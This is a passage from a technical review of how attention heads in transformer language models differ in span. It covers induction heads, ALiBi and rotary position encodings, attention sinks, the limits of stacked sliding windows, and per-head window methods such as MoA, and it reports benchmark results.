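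In ordinary models with two or more layers, induction heads appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens. The models' ability to use context improved sharply in the same period. One measure of this ability is how much lower the loss (negative log probability) is at the 500th token than at the 50th. This gap rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4. With a gap of 0.4, the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, as a geometric average.

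Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all of this benefit. For large models, the evidence was based on timing, and the researchers note that another change at the same moment could explain it. Experiments therefore show that a local head and a global head form as parts of one mechanism in small models, but this is a well-supported hypothesis for large ones.

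*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examined how the pair forms in two-layer models trained on sequences such as "A 0 B 1 A", where the correct continuation is 0. Loss fell suddenly to near zero as second-layer heads began attending to the correct label. Removing the first-layer heads' direct effect on the output, while keeping the second layer's activity unchanged, lowered accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%. The first-layer heads therefore mattered almost entirely through their effect on the second layer.

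Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, analysed a minimal in-context learning task in a modified transformer. They proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and found by experiment that three of these account for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head takes to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

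Scheibner and colleagues saw a similar order of learning in a 1.7-billion-parameter model they trained. Its predictions from short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while its predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly. Both results suggest that models learn to use nearby context first, though the quadratic rule comes from a simplified setting.

### Position encodings

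A model also needs information about where tokens are, and the way it gets this can make heads differ by design. In ALiBi, short for Attention with Linear Biases, each head subtracts a penalty from its scores in proportion to distance. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, introduced it to help models handle inputs longer than those in training. For a token *i* reading an earlier token *j*, the score becomes

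$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j - m_h\,(i-j)$$

where $m_h$ is a slope specific to head *h*. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. After the softmax, a penalty of 50 multiplies a token's weight relative to the current token by $e^{-50}$.

| Slope | Penalty at distance 100 | Relative weight at distance 100 | Distance at which relative weight halves |
|---|---|---|---|
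| 1/2 | 50 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1.4 tokens |
| 1/8 | 12.5 | 0.000004 | 5.5 tokens |
| 1/32 | 3.1 | 0.04 | 22 tokens |
| 1/128 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 89 tokens |
| 1/256 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 177 tokens |

These figures assume that the query matches every key equally well. A strong match can overcome a small penalty, so the head with slope 1/256 can still attend to a token hundreds of places back. At a distance of 10,000 tokens its penalty is 39, so even this head is effectively local.

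The slopes are fixed before training. Press and colleagues tried learning them, but the resulting models did not handle longer inputs well. They tried about ten sets by hand, and the best had slopes between 0 and 1, with more of them close to 0. On Wikipedia text, a model trained with ALiBi on 3,072-token inputs reached a perplexity of 17.60, compared with 18.67 for the same architecture with the original transformer's position encoding. Because the whole encoding changed, this comparison does not isolate the benefit of giving heads different slopes. ALiBi also imposes the differences between heads, so it remains unclear whether they would come to differ on their own.

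Rotary position embeddings, which Llama 3 and Gemma use, give every head the same treatment. The method splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair has its own speed. The fastest turns by one radian per token, and the slowest, in the original version, by about 1/10,000 of a radian. At distance *r*, a pair with speed *g* contributes

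$$|q|\,|k|\cos(g\,r - \varphi)$$

to the score, where |*q*| and |*k*| are the lengths of the pair's query and key, and $\varphi$ is the angle between them before rotation. For the slowest pair, 1,000 tokens of distance change the angle by only 0.1 radians, so a match counts almost as much there as next door. For the fastest pair, one token's difference reduces a perfect match to 54% of its strength. Heads can therefore separate by learning longer queries and keys in different pairs.

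Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) found in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* that most heads in Gemma 7B relied on the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions. Two of the 16 heads in the first layer stood out for their use of the fast pairs. Heads that used the fast pairs tended to attend by position alone, for instance always to the previous token.

The researchers also disputed the common view that rotary embeddings make attention fade with distance. They proved that for any query and any distance, some key makes the score peak at that distance. For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance. Rotary embeddings thus allow heads to be local without forcing them to be.

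Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) formalised the distinction in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. A head acts positionally on an input if each place keeps its score when the earlier tokens swap places, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. They proved that a head can do both only if it scores all earlier tokens equally. For example, if a token moves from place 3 to place 7, it must keep its old score and also take the score that belongs to place 7, so the two scores must be equal.

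Their measurements of Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 models matched this division, with symbolic heads using slow rotations and positional heads using moderately fast ones. The researchers also controlled which rotation speeds the head could use in small one-head models. The head failed at tasks that depended on position when it lacked fairly fast rotations, and did poorly at tasks that depended on content when it lacked slow ones.

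The incompatibility is proved mathematically, and experiments support the link to rotation speed. Neither fully explains attention span, because a symbolic head's match may be only two tokens back. The theorem also applies to one query at a time, so the same head can act positionally on one token and symbolically on the next. These studies do show that heads come to differ even when the position encoding is the same for all of them.

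### Heads with nothing to do

Some heads look global because they attend mostly to an attention sink. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* gives the example of head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia text, this head puts most of its weight on the first token, and setting its output to zero changes the model's predictions little. But on computer code it attends to various tokens, and setting its output to zero clearly worsens the predictions.

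The same researchers reproduced this in a one-layer model with a single head. In the training sequences, each character usually determined fixed probabilities for the next one, and the feed-forward layer learned these probabilities. After any of three trigger characters, however, the model had to copy the character before the trigger. The head learned to attend one token back on triggers and to the start token everywhere else.

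A mathematical analysis of a simplified version of this model explains how a sink grows. When the model already predicts well without the head, adding information from ordinary tokens makes the prediction worse, so training shifts the head's weight to the token with the smallest value vector. As the start token gains weight, training shrinks its value vector, which leads the head to put even more weight on it. Replacing the softmax with a function that lets all the weights be zero eliminated the sink in this small model. Checkpoints from the training of OLMo-7B, a much larger model, showed the same growing weights and shrinking values.

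The analysis shows how sinks form, but not why large models would benefit from having so many heads that do almost nothing. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks prevent over-mixing. Each attention layer averages information across tokens, and after many layers the tokens' vectors can become too similar to be useful. A head that attends to a sink adds almost nothing, which slows the mixing. When they changed one word of a prompt in Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other tokens' vectors without the start token than with it.

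If sinks limit over-mixing, models trained on longer inputs should have more of them, since there are more tokens to mix. The researchers trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the input length. Sinks were almost absent in the model trained on 128-token inputs and became much more common with longer ones, while the models reached similar losses. Larger models should also have more sinks. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the first token was 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. The training experiment is stronger evidence, because the Llama models differ in more than size. Both results are consistent with over-mixing, but neither rules out other reasons for the increase.

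Many of the heads that attend to a sink token by default may use very little of the distant text. One first-layer head in Gemma 7B attends to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. A cache of the first token and the last two would fully preserve its behavior. This is why keeping a few initial tokens, as Xiao and colleagues did with Llama 2, can greatly reduce the accuracy lost by using a window.

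Measuring layer 16 of Llama 2 7B only on Wikipedia, however, would make head 25 look idle and would not show how far back it needs to attend in a program.

### Specialisation under different masks

Most of the language models above trained with full attention in every layer, so any of their heads could become global if that helped. Heads that train inside a window may develop differently. A controlled comparison from August 2026 tested a version of this idea in vision encoders, the transformers that turn an image into vectors for a language model.

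He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs*, trained 32-layer encoders from scratch with the same data and settings, varying only the attention. One encoder used full attention in every layer. Another used full attention in only four layers. The other 28 divided the image into separate chunks of 64 patches (small squares of the image), and each patch could attend only within its own chunk.

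With full attention, some heads attended mostly to objects and others mostly to the background, and each head kept its preference from image to image. With chunks, the heads looked much more alike. He and colleagues measured this preference by calculating how often a random object patch receives more of a head's attention than a random background patch. A head that always favours objects or always favours the background scores 1, and a head with no preference scores 0.5. They averaged the score over all heads, layers and images.

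| Attention in the 28 layers | Specialisation score | Average on 20 image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chunks | 0.577 | 37.35 |
| Sliding window, patches in chunk order | 0.588 | 38.09 |
| Sliding window, patches row by row | 0.600 | 38.80 |
| Full attention | 0.606 | 40.92 |
| Full attention with a learned sink | 0.611 | 39.95 |

The averages are all close to 0.5 because they include many heads with only weak preferences. Measured from 0.5, chunks reduced specialisation by about a quarter. Sliding windows recovered most of the loss, even though each patch could still attend to only 128 others. Whether information can cross window boundaries, and how the patches are ordered, seem to matter more than whether every head can read everything at once. More specialisation was not always better, since full attention with a sink had the highest score but did worse on the benchmarks than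 full attention without one.

The experiment used a single random seed, so differences of a few thousandths could be noise. He and colleagues also measured 16 publicly available encoders. The 11 with full attention scored between 0.610 and 0.648, and the five with chunks scored between 0.584 and 0.586. This confirmation is weaker than it appears because four of the five chunked models share the same encoder design.

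The comparison shows experimentally that the mask used in training affects how much heads specialise in these encoders. For language models this remains a conjecture. The heads in the image study differed in what they attended to, and the score does not measure attention distance. Vision encoders also attend in every direction and do not predict a next token, so they have no direct counterpart to an induction head searching thousands of tokens of earlier text. If the effect carries over, a language model trained with the same short window in every head could have heads that differ less, and the head types found in full-attention models would be an unreliable guide to what it had learned.

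## What is lost when every head gets the same short window

A uniform short window barely affects local heads. But a head that copies a name from page one can no longer attend to that name, so it can use the name only if tokens in between have relayed it. How much a uniform window harms a model depends largely on how well the model relays information this way.

### How far stacked windows can reach

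Each layer can carry information forward by at most *w* − 1 places, so the reach of stacked windows grows with depth. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, derive the greatest possible distance after *L* layers:

$$R_L = L\,(w-1)$$

For 32 layers and a 4,096-token window this is 131,040 tokens, which matches the theoretical span that Jiang and colleagues gave for Mistral 7B.

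Only information present from the first layer can travel the full distance. *CItruS* (2024) points out that models process particular kinds of information in particular layers, so some of it may disappear after only a few windows. If layer 28 of 32 is the first to record in a token's vector that a string of digits is an account number, only four layers remain to pass this on to later tokens, so it can travel at most four windows.

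Passing a fact along also requires an intermediate token to store it before the model has read the question. Suppose a document gives an access code at token 1,000 and a question at token 9,000 asks for it. To relay the code in one stop, a token must lie within 4,095 places of both, which leaves only tokens 4,905 to 5,095. A head at one of those tokens must attend to the code and write it into that token's vector, even if the surrounding text is about something else. Any other fact in the document might be needed instead, and a fixed-length vector can hold only a limited number of them. With full attention, a head can look up the code directly after the model has read the question.

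The residual connection is a further obstacle. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so most of a token's vector usually carries over to the next layer. Only the part that attention adds brings in information from other tokens.

### A toy model of the relay

Suppose that in each layer 95% of the influence on a token stays where it is, and 5% moves by one full window. The number of windows that a given share of influence crosses in *L* layers then follows a binomial distribution:

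$$P(k) = \binom{L}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{L-k}$$

With 32 layers, influence crosses 1.6 windows on average.

| Windows crossed | Distance with *w* = 4,096 | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 4,096 tokens | 81% |
| 2 or more | 8,192 | 48% |
| 3 or more | 12,288 | 21% |
| 5 or more | 20,480 | 2% |
| 6 or more | 24,576 | 0.5% |
| 10 or more | 40,960 | 0.0002% |

About two parts in a million of the influence cross ten windows, which is less than a third of the theoretical reach. In one respect the model overestimates how far influence travels, because it assumes every move covers a whole window, whereas a head that averaged evenly over its window would move influence by half a window on average.

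Guangxuan Xiao reached a similar conclusion in 2025 by a different argument. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* summarises the result that the useful reach of stacked sliding windows is proportional to the window size, however many layers are stacked. The blog post *what i've been reading* (2025) sets out the steps.

Xiao first assumes that there are no residual connections and that each head spreads its weight evenly over the window. Information then moves a random distance between 0 and *w* − 1 in each layer, and over many layers the total distance approaches a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 0.29*w*√*L*. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) had proved a similar square-root law for image networks in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, and *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (2026) draws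 the same parallel.

The parallel is imperfect because a causal window extends only backwards, so its steps add up, whereas an image filter usually extends in both directions and its steps partly cancel. With 32 layers, the bell curve is centred about 16 windows back and has a standard deviation of 1.6 windows. The square root therefore describes how widely influence is spread. With a 4,096-token window, the spread is so wide that no single token supplies more than about 0.006% of the total.

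Adding the residual connection gives the stronger result. If a share α of each vector carries over in every layer, information must pass through the remaining share, 1 − α, at every hop. Xiao bounds the influence at distance *d* by a constant times (1 − α)^(*d*/*w*). The distance at which this factor falls to a small threshold ε is

$$D = w \cdot \frac{|\ln \varepsilon|}{|\ln(1-\alpha)|}$$

With ε = 1%, this gives two windows for α = 0.9 and about 1.5 for α = 0.95.

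The toy model also uses α = 0.95, but its influence falls below 1% only after about five windows. The results differ because information can take many routes. To cross ten windows in 32 layers, it can move in any ten of those layers, which gives about 64.5 million combinations. Xiao's formula treats the number of routes as a constant, but it grows with depth. When the toy model has 64 layers, the share that crosses ten windows rises from two in a million to about 1.2 in a thousand. If each of the 64 layers moves only 2.5% instead of 5%, however, the share is about four in a million. Added depth therefore helps only if the contribution of each layer does not shrink in proportion.

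Both calculations assume that heads average, so every token passes on the same small share in every layer. A trained head that puts nearly all its weight on one token and writes a large vector can instead copy that token's content almost whole, and a chain of such copies could carry a fact across many windows. Luo and colleagues found that the effective reach of image networks grew during training. The calculations therefore apply to a typical token that no head has learned to relay.

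### Measured relay in trained models

DeLise and Cromelin tested whether trained models relay facts in this way. Each prompt gave a secret code, continued with neutral filler and ended by asking for the code. The model had to score the right answer above three others, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. They kept the keys and values of only the last 512 tokens. As a control, they gave each model just the last 512 tokens of text, which it processed from scratch.

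Once the code was outside those 512 tokens, the control scored close to chance. The models with a rolling cache could do better, because they had computed some of the cached keys and values while the code was still within range. The table shows how often they chose correctly when the code was just out of range. The second test used a longer phrase to introduce the code.

| Model | Code 2 tokens before the final window | Code 10 tokens before the final window, longer phrase |
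|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 96% |

In a harder version, the prompt first gave an instruction that the secret code would follow a certain marker, and the marker and code appeared 32 to 1,024 filler tokens later. The code was 32 to 256 tokens past the edge of the final window. With less than 512 tokens of filler between instruction and code, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. With at least 512, they averaged 62.9% and 39.9%, while the other three models stayed close to chance.

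Relay therefore does occur, and in some models it is strong just beyond the window. But the most distant code was only 768 tokens back, or 1.5 windows, whereas Mistral's 32 layers could in theory reach back 16,352 tokens with this window. Choosing among four answers is also easier than writing out a code, and each prompt contained only one fact worth relaying, so a long document with hundreds of facts would be a harder test.

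### Windows imposed after training

*Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, August 2026) changes the attention mask of trained models to a uniform window, without further training. Each token can attend to the first four tokens, which serve as sinks, and to the most recent ones. The paper tests whether this simple method can compete with linear attention, which replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size summary. It concludes that the method usually can and recommends it for small memory budgets, so its figures for the loss relative to full attention come from advocates of the method.

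With a window of 64 tokens, models kept 99% of their average score on six tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning. Ten of the eleven models, which ranged from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters, lost between 0.3 and 1.2 points. The eleventh model's published scores are identical with and without the window on every test, which looks like a reporting error. Most of the loss came from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge whose prompts began with five worked examples. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 65.4 to 60.6 on MMLU but stayed within half a point on most of the other tests, where the questions are short enough for 64 tokens to cover much of the input.

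The same model failed when the answer lay further back. The scores below are for the third of three needle-in-a-haystack tests.

| Window | Input of 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.8 | 56.2 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| 256 | 100 | 68.0 | 50.2 | 19.6 |
| 512 | 100 | 90.4 | 64.8 | 23.0 |
| Full attention | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.8 |

With a 256-token window and a 4,096-token input, the model's score fell to 20% of the original. On BABILong, which hides the facts needed for simple reasoning questions inside passages from books, it fell to 25%, from 60 to 15.

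Quadrupling the window from 128 to 512 tokens raised the needle score on the longest input by only 5.8 points. A 512-token window covers an eighth of that input, so if the needles were spread evenly, a model that could not relay information from beyond the window would find about 12.5% of them. The score of 23% suggests that some information crossed the edge of the window, though most did not.

Writing tasks also needed larger windows. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including long-context tests with inputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

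| Test | Full attention | Window of 64 | Window of 256 | Window of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 75.6 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 41.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.0 | 12.8 | 40.2 | 39.6 |
| RULER | 98.6 | 4.0 | 17.7 | 22.7 |
| LongBench | 36.5 | 12.8 | 14.7 | 17.2 |
| LongBench-v2 | 31.8 | 22.0 | 28.3 | 29.0 |
| BABILong, 16,000 tokens | 61.0 | 32.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 |

GSM8K problems are short, but the model writes out its solution step by step, so the question probably falls outside a 64-token window before the solution is complete. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model on this test, scored 49.2 with a 512-token window and 50.8 with full attention. On RULER, it scored 24.5 with the same window and 98.9 with full attention. A few hundred tokens can therefore be enough for a model to follow its own reasoning but far too few for retrieval.

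### Retraining a model to use a window

Imposing a window on a trained model harms it in two ways. It changes the distribution of attention the heads learned with, and it removes direct access to distant text. In *SWAA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to fix each problem separately. To address the first, they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B with the window in place on about 16,000 long-context examples, adjusting a small set of added weights. To restore access to distant text, they tested two methods. One gave some layers full attention. The other kept the window while the model read the prompt, then gave all layers full attention while it wrote its answer.

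Their main test was LongMemEval, which consists of questions about past chat sessions. Their inputs averaged 24,000 tokens. They also used a RULER task with several needles in 128,000 tokens. They ran each test on two versions of the model, one that writes out its reasoning first and one that usually answers briefly. All the windows below are 2,000 tokens.

| Attention | LongMemEval, reasoning | LongMemEval, brief | RULER, reasoning | RULER, brief |
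|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention, original model | 73.0 | 62.0 | 85.6 | 92.8 |
| Window everywhere | 3.2 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Window everywhere, fine-tuned | 18.8 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned, full attention while answering | 57.9 | 42.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Fine-tuned, full attention in every second layer | 63.6 | 54.6 | 59.0 | 62.2 |
| Fine-tuned, both kinds of full attention | 73.2 | 58.8 | 74.0 | 85.8 |

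Fine-tuning alone recovered 22% of the points the reasoning model had lost on LongMemEval and 25% of those the brief model had lost. It recovered none on RULER. Without fine-tuning, the two models scored 13.2 and 19.8 on LongMemEval with a window four times as large, so attending to more of the recent text did not solve the problem either. The fine-tuning was light, with a single pass through the data, so longer training might teach a model to relay more information. But most of the recovery came from letting some heads attend to distant text again.

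It also mattered which layers had full attention. Before fine-tuning, with full attention while answering, the reasoning model scored 59.2 when the odd-numbered layers had full attention and 32.2 when the even-numbered layers did. This gap is hard to explain if all layers contribute equally to attending to distant tokens.

Yu and colleagues measured speed on prompts of 128,000 tokens with 512-token answers. After fine-tuning, either form of full attention alone kept almost 90% of the original accuracy at nearly twice the speed. Using both kept nearly all of the accuracy, with a speedup of a little over 30%. However, full attention while answering saves no cache memory, because the model needs the keys and values of the entire prompt until the answer is finished.

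### The case for simple local attention

The most prominent evidence for uniform windows comes from an older paper, *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2022), in which Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues compared eight more efficient forms of attention. They trained a model of each kind from scratch on long documents, then fine-tuned it for question answering, document retrieval and detecting politically extreme news. In the best simple method, each token attended to its own block of 128 tokens and half of each neighbouring block. This method scored 72.9 on TriviaQA, a question-answering dataset, against 31.9 to 71.4 for the six methods that were not purely local. The only method with lower perplexity than this one also included local attention.

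These models differ from today's language models in ways that make a window less harmful. They were encoders, which can attend in both directions and do not generate text. For TriviaQA, the model marked the answer's position in the document, so information about the answer did not have to reach the end of the input. The question's tokens were also global, so they could attend to every token and every token could attend to them. A token deep in the document could therefore compare its surroundings with the question directly, and no earlier token had to store a fact for a question that came later.

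Xiong and colleagues tested how much these long-range links mattered by removing them. They first replaced the overlapping blocks with non-overlapping blocks of 256 tokens, then also removed the global tokens.

| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA | Document retrieval | News classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping blocks and global tokens | 3.39 | 72.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
| Separate blocks and global tokens | 3.52 | 73.2 | 86.3 | 96.5 |
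| Separate blocks only | 3.54 | 61.0 | 85.4 | 94.6 |

Without global tokens, information could pass between blocks only through their overlap. Removing the overlap did not hurt performance on the three tasks, so relay through neighbouring windows seems to have contributed nothing there. Removing the global tokens lowered the TriviaQA score by 12 points. The study therefore supports local attention combined with a direct route to the question, a weaker claim than its title suggests. It also did not include a model with full attention, so it cannot show how much any of the eight methods lost.

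### Tests that need distant text

A benchmark with long inputs may not test distant reading. In the document-retrieval task, the model with separate blocks and no global tokens could use only the first 256 tokens of each document, yet it scored slightly better than the model with every long-range link. Xiong and colleagues note that the relevant text tends to appear at the start of the Wikipedia page. Running a benchmark with all long-range access removed is a useful check. If the score barely changes, the benchmark is a poor measure of what a model loses when its attention is limited to a short window.

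LongBench-v2 can understate the damage from short windows because its questions are hard and multiple-choice. Qwen3-4B got about 35% right with full attention, while random guessing gives 25%, so a window that left the model unable to use the text might lower its score by only about ten points. This helps explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a 512-token window, lost less than three points on LongBench-v2 but about three-quarters of its score on RULER. RULER probably exaggerates the effect on everyday work because it measures the loss of one ability. Yu and colleagues point out that its tasks are almost all synthetic and mostly needle retrieval. They relied mainly on LongMemEval, whose questions are more varied.

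Perplexity also barely shows the loss, because the few words that depend on a distant fact have little weight in the average. In the 2022 experiment, removing the global tokens raised perplexity only from 3.52 to 3.54 but cut the TriviaQA score by a sixth.

### Windows present during training

A model trained with a window can adjust all its weights to it, which may reduce the harm to quality. *LT2* (2026) compared looped transformers, which run the same stack of layers four times, trained with either full attention or a window. At 0.6 billion parameters, the windowed model's perplexity was 12.87, against 11.92 for full attention. At 1.3 billion, it was 10.42 against 9.87, a gap of 6%, and the windowed model's average score on eight short tests was two points lower. These losses are moderate, but neither measure depends much on distant facts, so the comparison doesn't show how well the windowed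 models retrieve them.

The relay experiments hint that training with sliding windows may teach models to relay information. Mistral 7B and Muse Glimmer, the two models that best preserved a code after it left the cache, both include such windows in their published designs. Muse Glimmer repeats three layers with 2,048-token windows followed by one with full attention, though the researchers cut the cache to 512 tokens in every layer for their tests. The two models also differ from the others in size, data and many other respects. To settle the question, DeLise and Cromelin propose comparing matched models that differ only in whether training includes a rolling cache and tasks that require information to cross its edge.

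A model can also learn another route to distant text during training if its design includes one. *RATTENTION* combines a window with linear attention, which carries a running summary of earlier tokens. At 3 and 12 billion parameters, it consistently matched full attention with a 512-token window. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization*, published in 2026, alternates windowed layers with recurrent ones, which also keep a running memory. Larger windows did not improve its long-context results, because with a short window the model relied less on attention and trained its recurrent memory better. A short window therefore need not hurt performance when another component carries distant information, but a model given a window only after training must rely on whatever relay its heads happen to have learned.

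## Assigning spans to the heads of a trained model

The alternative to a uniform window is to keep full attention for the heads that need distant text and shorten the spans of the others. It is hard to find those heads, and to work out how much span each of the others can lose, without testing every combination.

### A window rule for each head

*Mixture of Attention Spans*, first posted in 2024 and accepted at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2025, presents MoA, a method that chooses a window for each head without changing the model's weights. In one test, the researchers applied a 2,000-token window to three layers at a time, on inputs of 8,000 tokens. Accuracy on key-value retrieval was 0.29, 0.81 or 0.94, depending on which three layers had the window, although each version saved the same amount of memory.

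MoA describes the window of each head with two numbers, α and β, and the input length *N*:

$$S = \alpha + \beta N$$

Because α is a fixed number of tokens and β is a fraction of the input length, heads with the same window at one input length can have different windows at another.

| Rule | Window for 8,192 tokens | Window for 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| α = 2,048, β = 0 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| α = 1,024, β = 0.125 | 2,048 | 3,072 |
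| α = 0, β = 0.25 | 2,048 | 4,096 |

The first rule suits a head that always attends to the last sentences, while the final rule suits a head that attends more widely as the document grows. When the researchers let the method choose freely, it found heads of both kinds. Any head with β above zero needs more memory for longer inputs, and the researchers leave rules with a fixed upper limit to future work.

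### Estimating the damage from a mask

To choose among the rules, MoA estimates how much the loss would rise if a mask hid one token from one head. Write $A_{ij}$ for the weight that the head gives token *j* when it updates token *i*, and *L* for the loss. Hiding token *j* changes the weights in two ways. The weight on *j* drops to zero, and because the remaining weights must still sum to one, each of them grows by $A_{in}A_{ij}/(1-A_{ij})$. Multiplying each change by the sensitivity of the loss to that weight and adding the products gives the estimate:

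$$E_{ij} = -A_{ij}\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{ij}} + \sum_{n \ne j} \frac{A_{in}A_{ij}}{1-A_{ij}}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_{in}}$$

The first term is the effect of losing the token, and the second is the effect of moving its weight to the other tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.5 on a name and 0.3 and 0.2 on two other words. Suppose also that the sensitivity is −2 for the name and zero for the other two, so only more weight on the name would lower the loss. The first term is then 1 and the second is 0, so hiding the name is estimated to raise the loss by 1. If the other two words were just as useful, with a sensitivity of −2 each, the second term would be −1 and the estimated increase would be zero.

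The sensitivity is more informative than the attention weight alone because it also depends on the token's value vector. A token with a large weight and a tiny value vector has a first term near zero. An attention sink can still matter through the second term, because removing it increases the weights on all the other tokens. MoA avoids that problem by never masking the first 64 tokens.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly with the weights, which is reasonable for small changes. It is least reliable for the tokens that matter most, since hiding a token with a weight of 0.9 makes every other weight ten times larger.

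### Choosing rules under a density limit

Adding up the estimates for all the tokens that a rule would hide gives the predicted cost of that rule for that head, $\Delta L_{h,r}$. MoA then picks one rule per head so as to

$$\text{minimise } \sum_h \Delta L_{h,r_h} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{H}\sum_h d_{r_h} \le d_{\max}$$

where *H* is the number of heads, $d_r$ is the density of rule *r* and $d_{\max}$ is the limit. This is an integer optimisation problem, and the researchers pass it to a commercial solver.

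An added restriction limits each layer to at most two different rules, because the software generates text faster when the heads in a layer fall into a few groups. In practice each layer therefore has at most two window sizes, but the sizes and the number of heads with each vary from layer to layer.

A plan that works for 8,000 tokens may be wrong for 2,000, so the researchers profile the model on 50 documents at each of three lengths (2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 tokens) and solve for plans that trade off the losses at all three. This leaves about ten plans, from which the researchers choose the one with the lowest perplexity on separate documents of 12,000 tokens. This favours rules that carry over to a length not used in profiling. The procedure took about an hour and a half for a 7-billion-parameter model and eight and a half hours for one with 70 billion.

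The weak point is the sum over heads, which treats the damage from restricting one head as independent of what happens to the others. The objective therefore does not prevent a plan from restricting two heads that do the same copying. The check on 12,000-token documents may catch the worst cases, but only among the ten or so plans the solver has already produced.

### Uneven heads matter more than uneven layers

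To find out how much each part of the design contributes, the researchers started from a uniform window and added one kind of freedom at a time. They used Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama 2, at a density of 25%, so the average window for an 8,000-token input was about 2,000 tokens.

| Windows | Retrieval accuracy, 8,000 tokens | Retrieval accuracy, 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.15 |
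| Different for each layer | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Different for each head | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Different for each head, scaling with length | 0.98 | 0.43 |

Nearly all of the gain at 8,000 tokens came from letting heads in the same layer have different windows. A layer-wise plan gives every head in a layer the same window, so if one head needs the whole input, either they all get a long window or that head can't attend to everything it needs. The last step, using rules that scale with length, added two or three points on a test of 100 questions, which could be noise.

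With the uniform window, the model seems to have relayed almost nothing from outside it. If the keys were spread evenly, a model that could read only the last quarter of the input would find about a quarter of the keys it finds with full attention. At 16,000 tokens, Vicuna-7B finds 62% of the keys with full attention, and a quarter of that is about 15%, which is the observed score. The score of 0.43 is about 70% of what the intact model achieves.

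Choosing whole layers can also work well if the choice is based on measured loss. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (2026) gives nine layers of a model full attention and the rest a window. Accuracy was 64.6% when the nine layers were chosen by their effect on the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the usual loss, 54.2% when they were regularly spaced, and 38.2% when they were chosen from their attention patterns. Eighteen regularly spaced layers gave 65.0%, about the same as the nine chosen by loss. The low score for selection by attention patterns fits the earlier finding that attention weights are a poor guide when most of a model must use a window.

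### Results on Llama 3

At a density of 50%, the researchers compared MoA with full attention and with StreamingLLM, the 2023 method that gives every head the same window of recent tokens plus a few initial tokens. The company Gradient had extended the Llama 3 models to handle 262,000 tokens. LV-Eval and LongBench are collections of long-document tasks such as question answering and summarisation.

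| Model and attention | Retrieval, 4,000 tokens | Retrieval, 16,000 tokens | LV-Eval | LongBench | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, full attention | 0.99 | 0.97 | 17.49 | 43.69 | 4.52 |
| 8B, StreamingLLM | 0.68 | 0.52 | 11.16 | 38.22 | 4.79 |
| 8B, MoA | 0.99 | 1.00 | 17.46 | 42.97 | 4.49 |
| 70B, full attention | 1.00 | 0.93 | 24.51 | 49.10 | 3.67 |
| 70B, StreamingLLM | 0.20 | 0.04 | 17.45 | 42.53 | 4.26 |
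| 70B, MoA | 1.00 | 0.94 | 23.65 | 47.79 | 3.75 |

MoA matched full attention on retrieval and lost at most 4% on the other tasks. The same plan also worked on inputs far longer than those used to choose it. On inputs of 64,000 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model retrieved 92% of the keys with MoA, against 93% with full attention and 48% with StreamingLLM. At 256,000 tokens MoA scored 0.46 and full attention 0.37, but full attention was failing most of the time at that length, so matching it means less.

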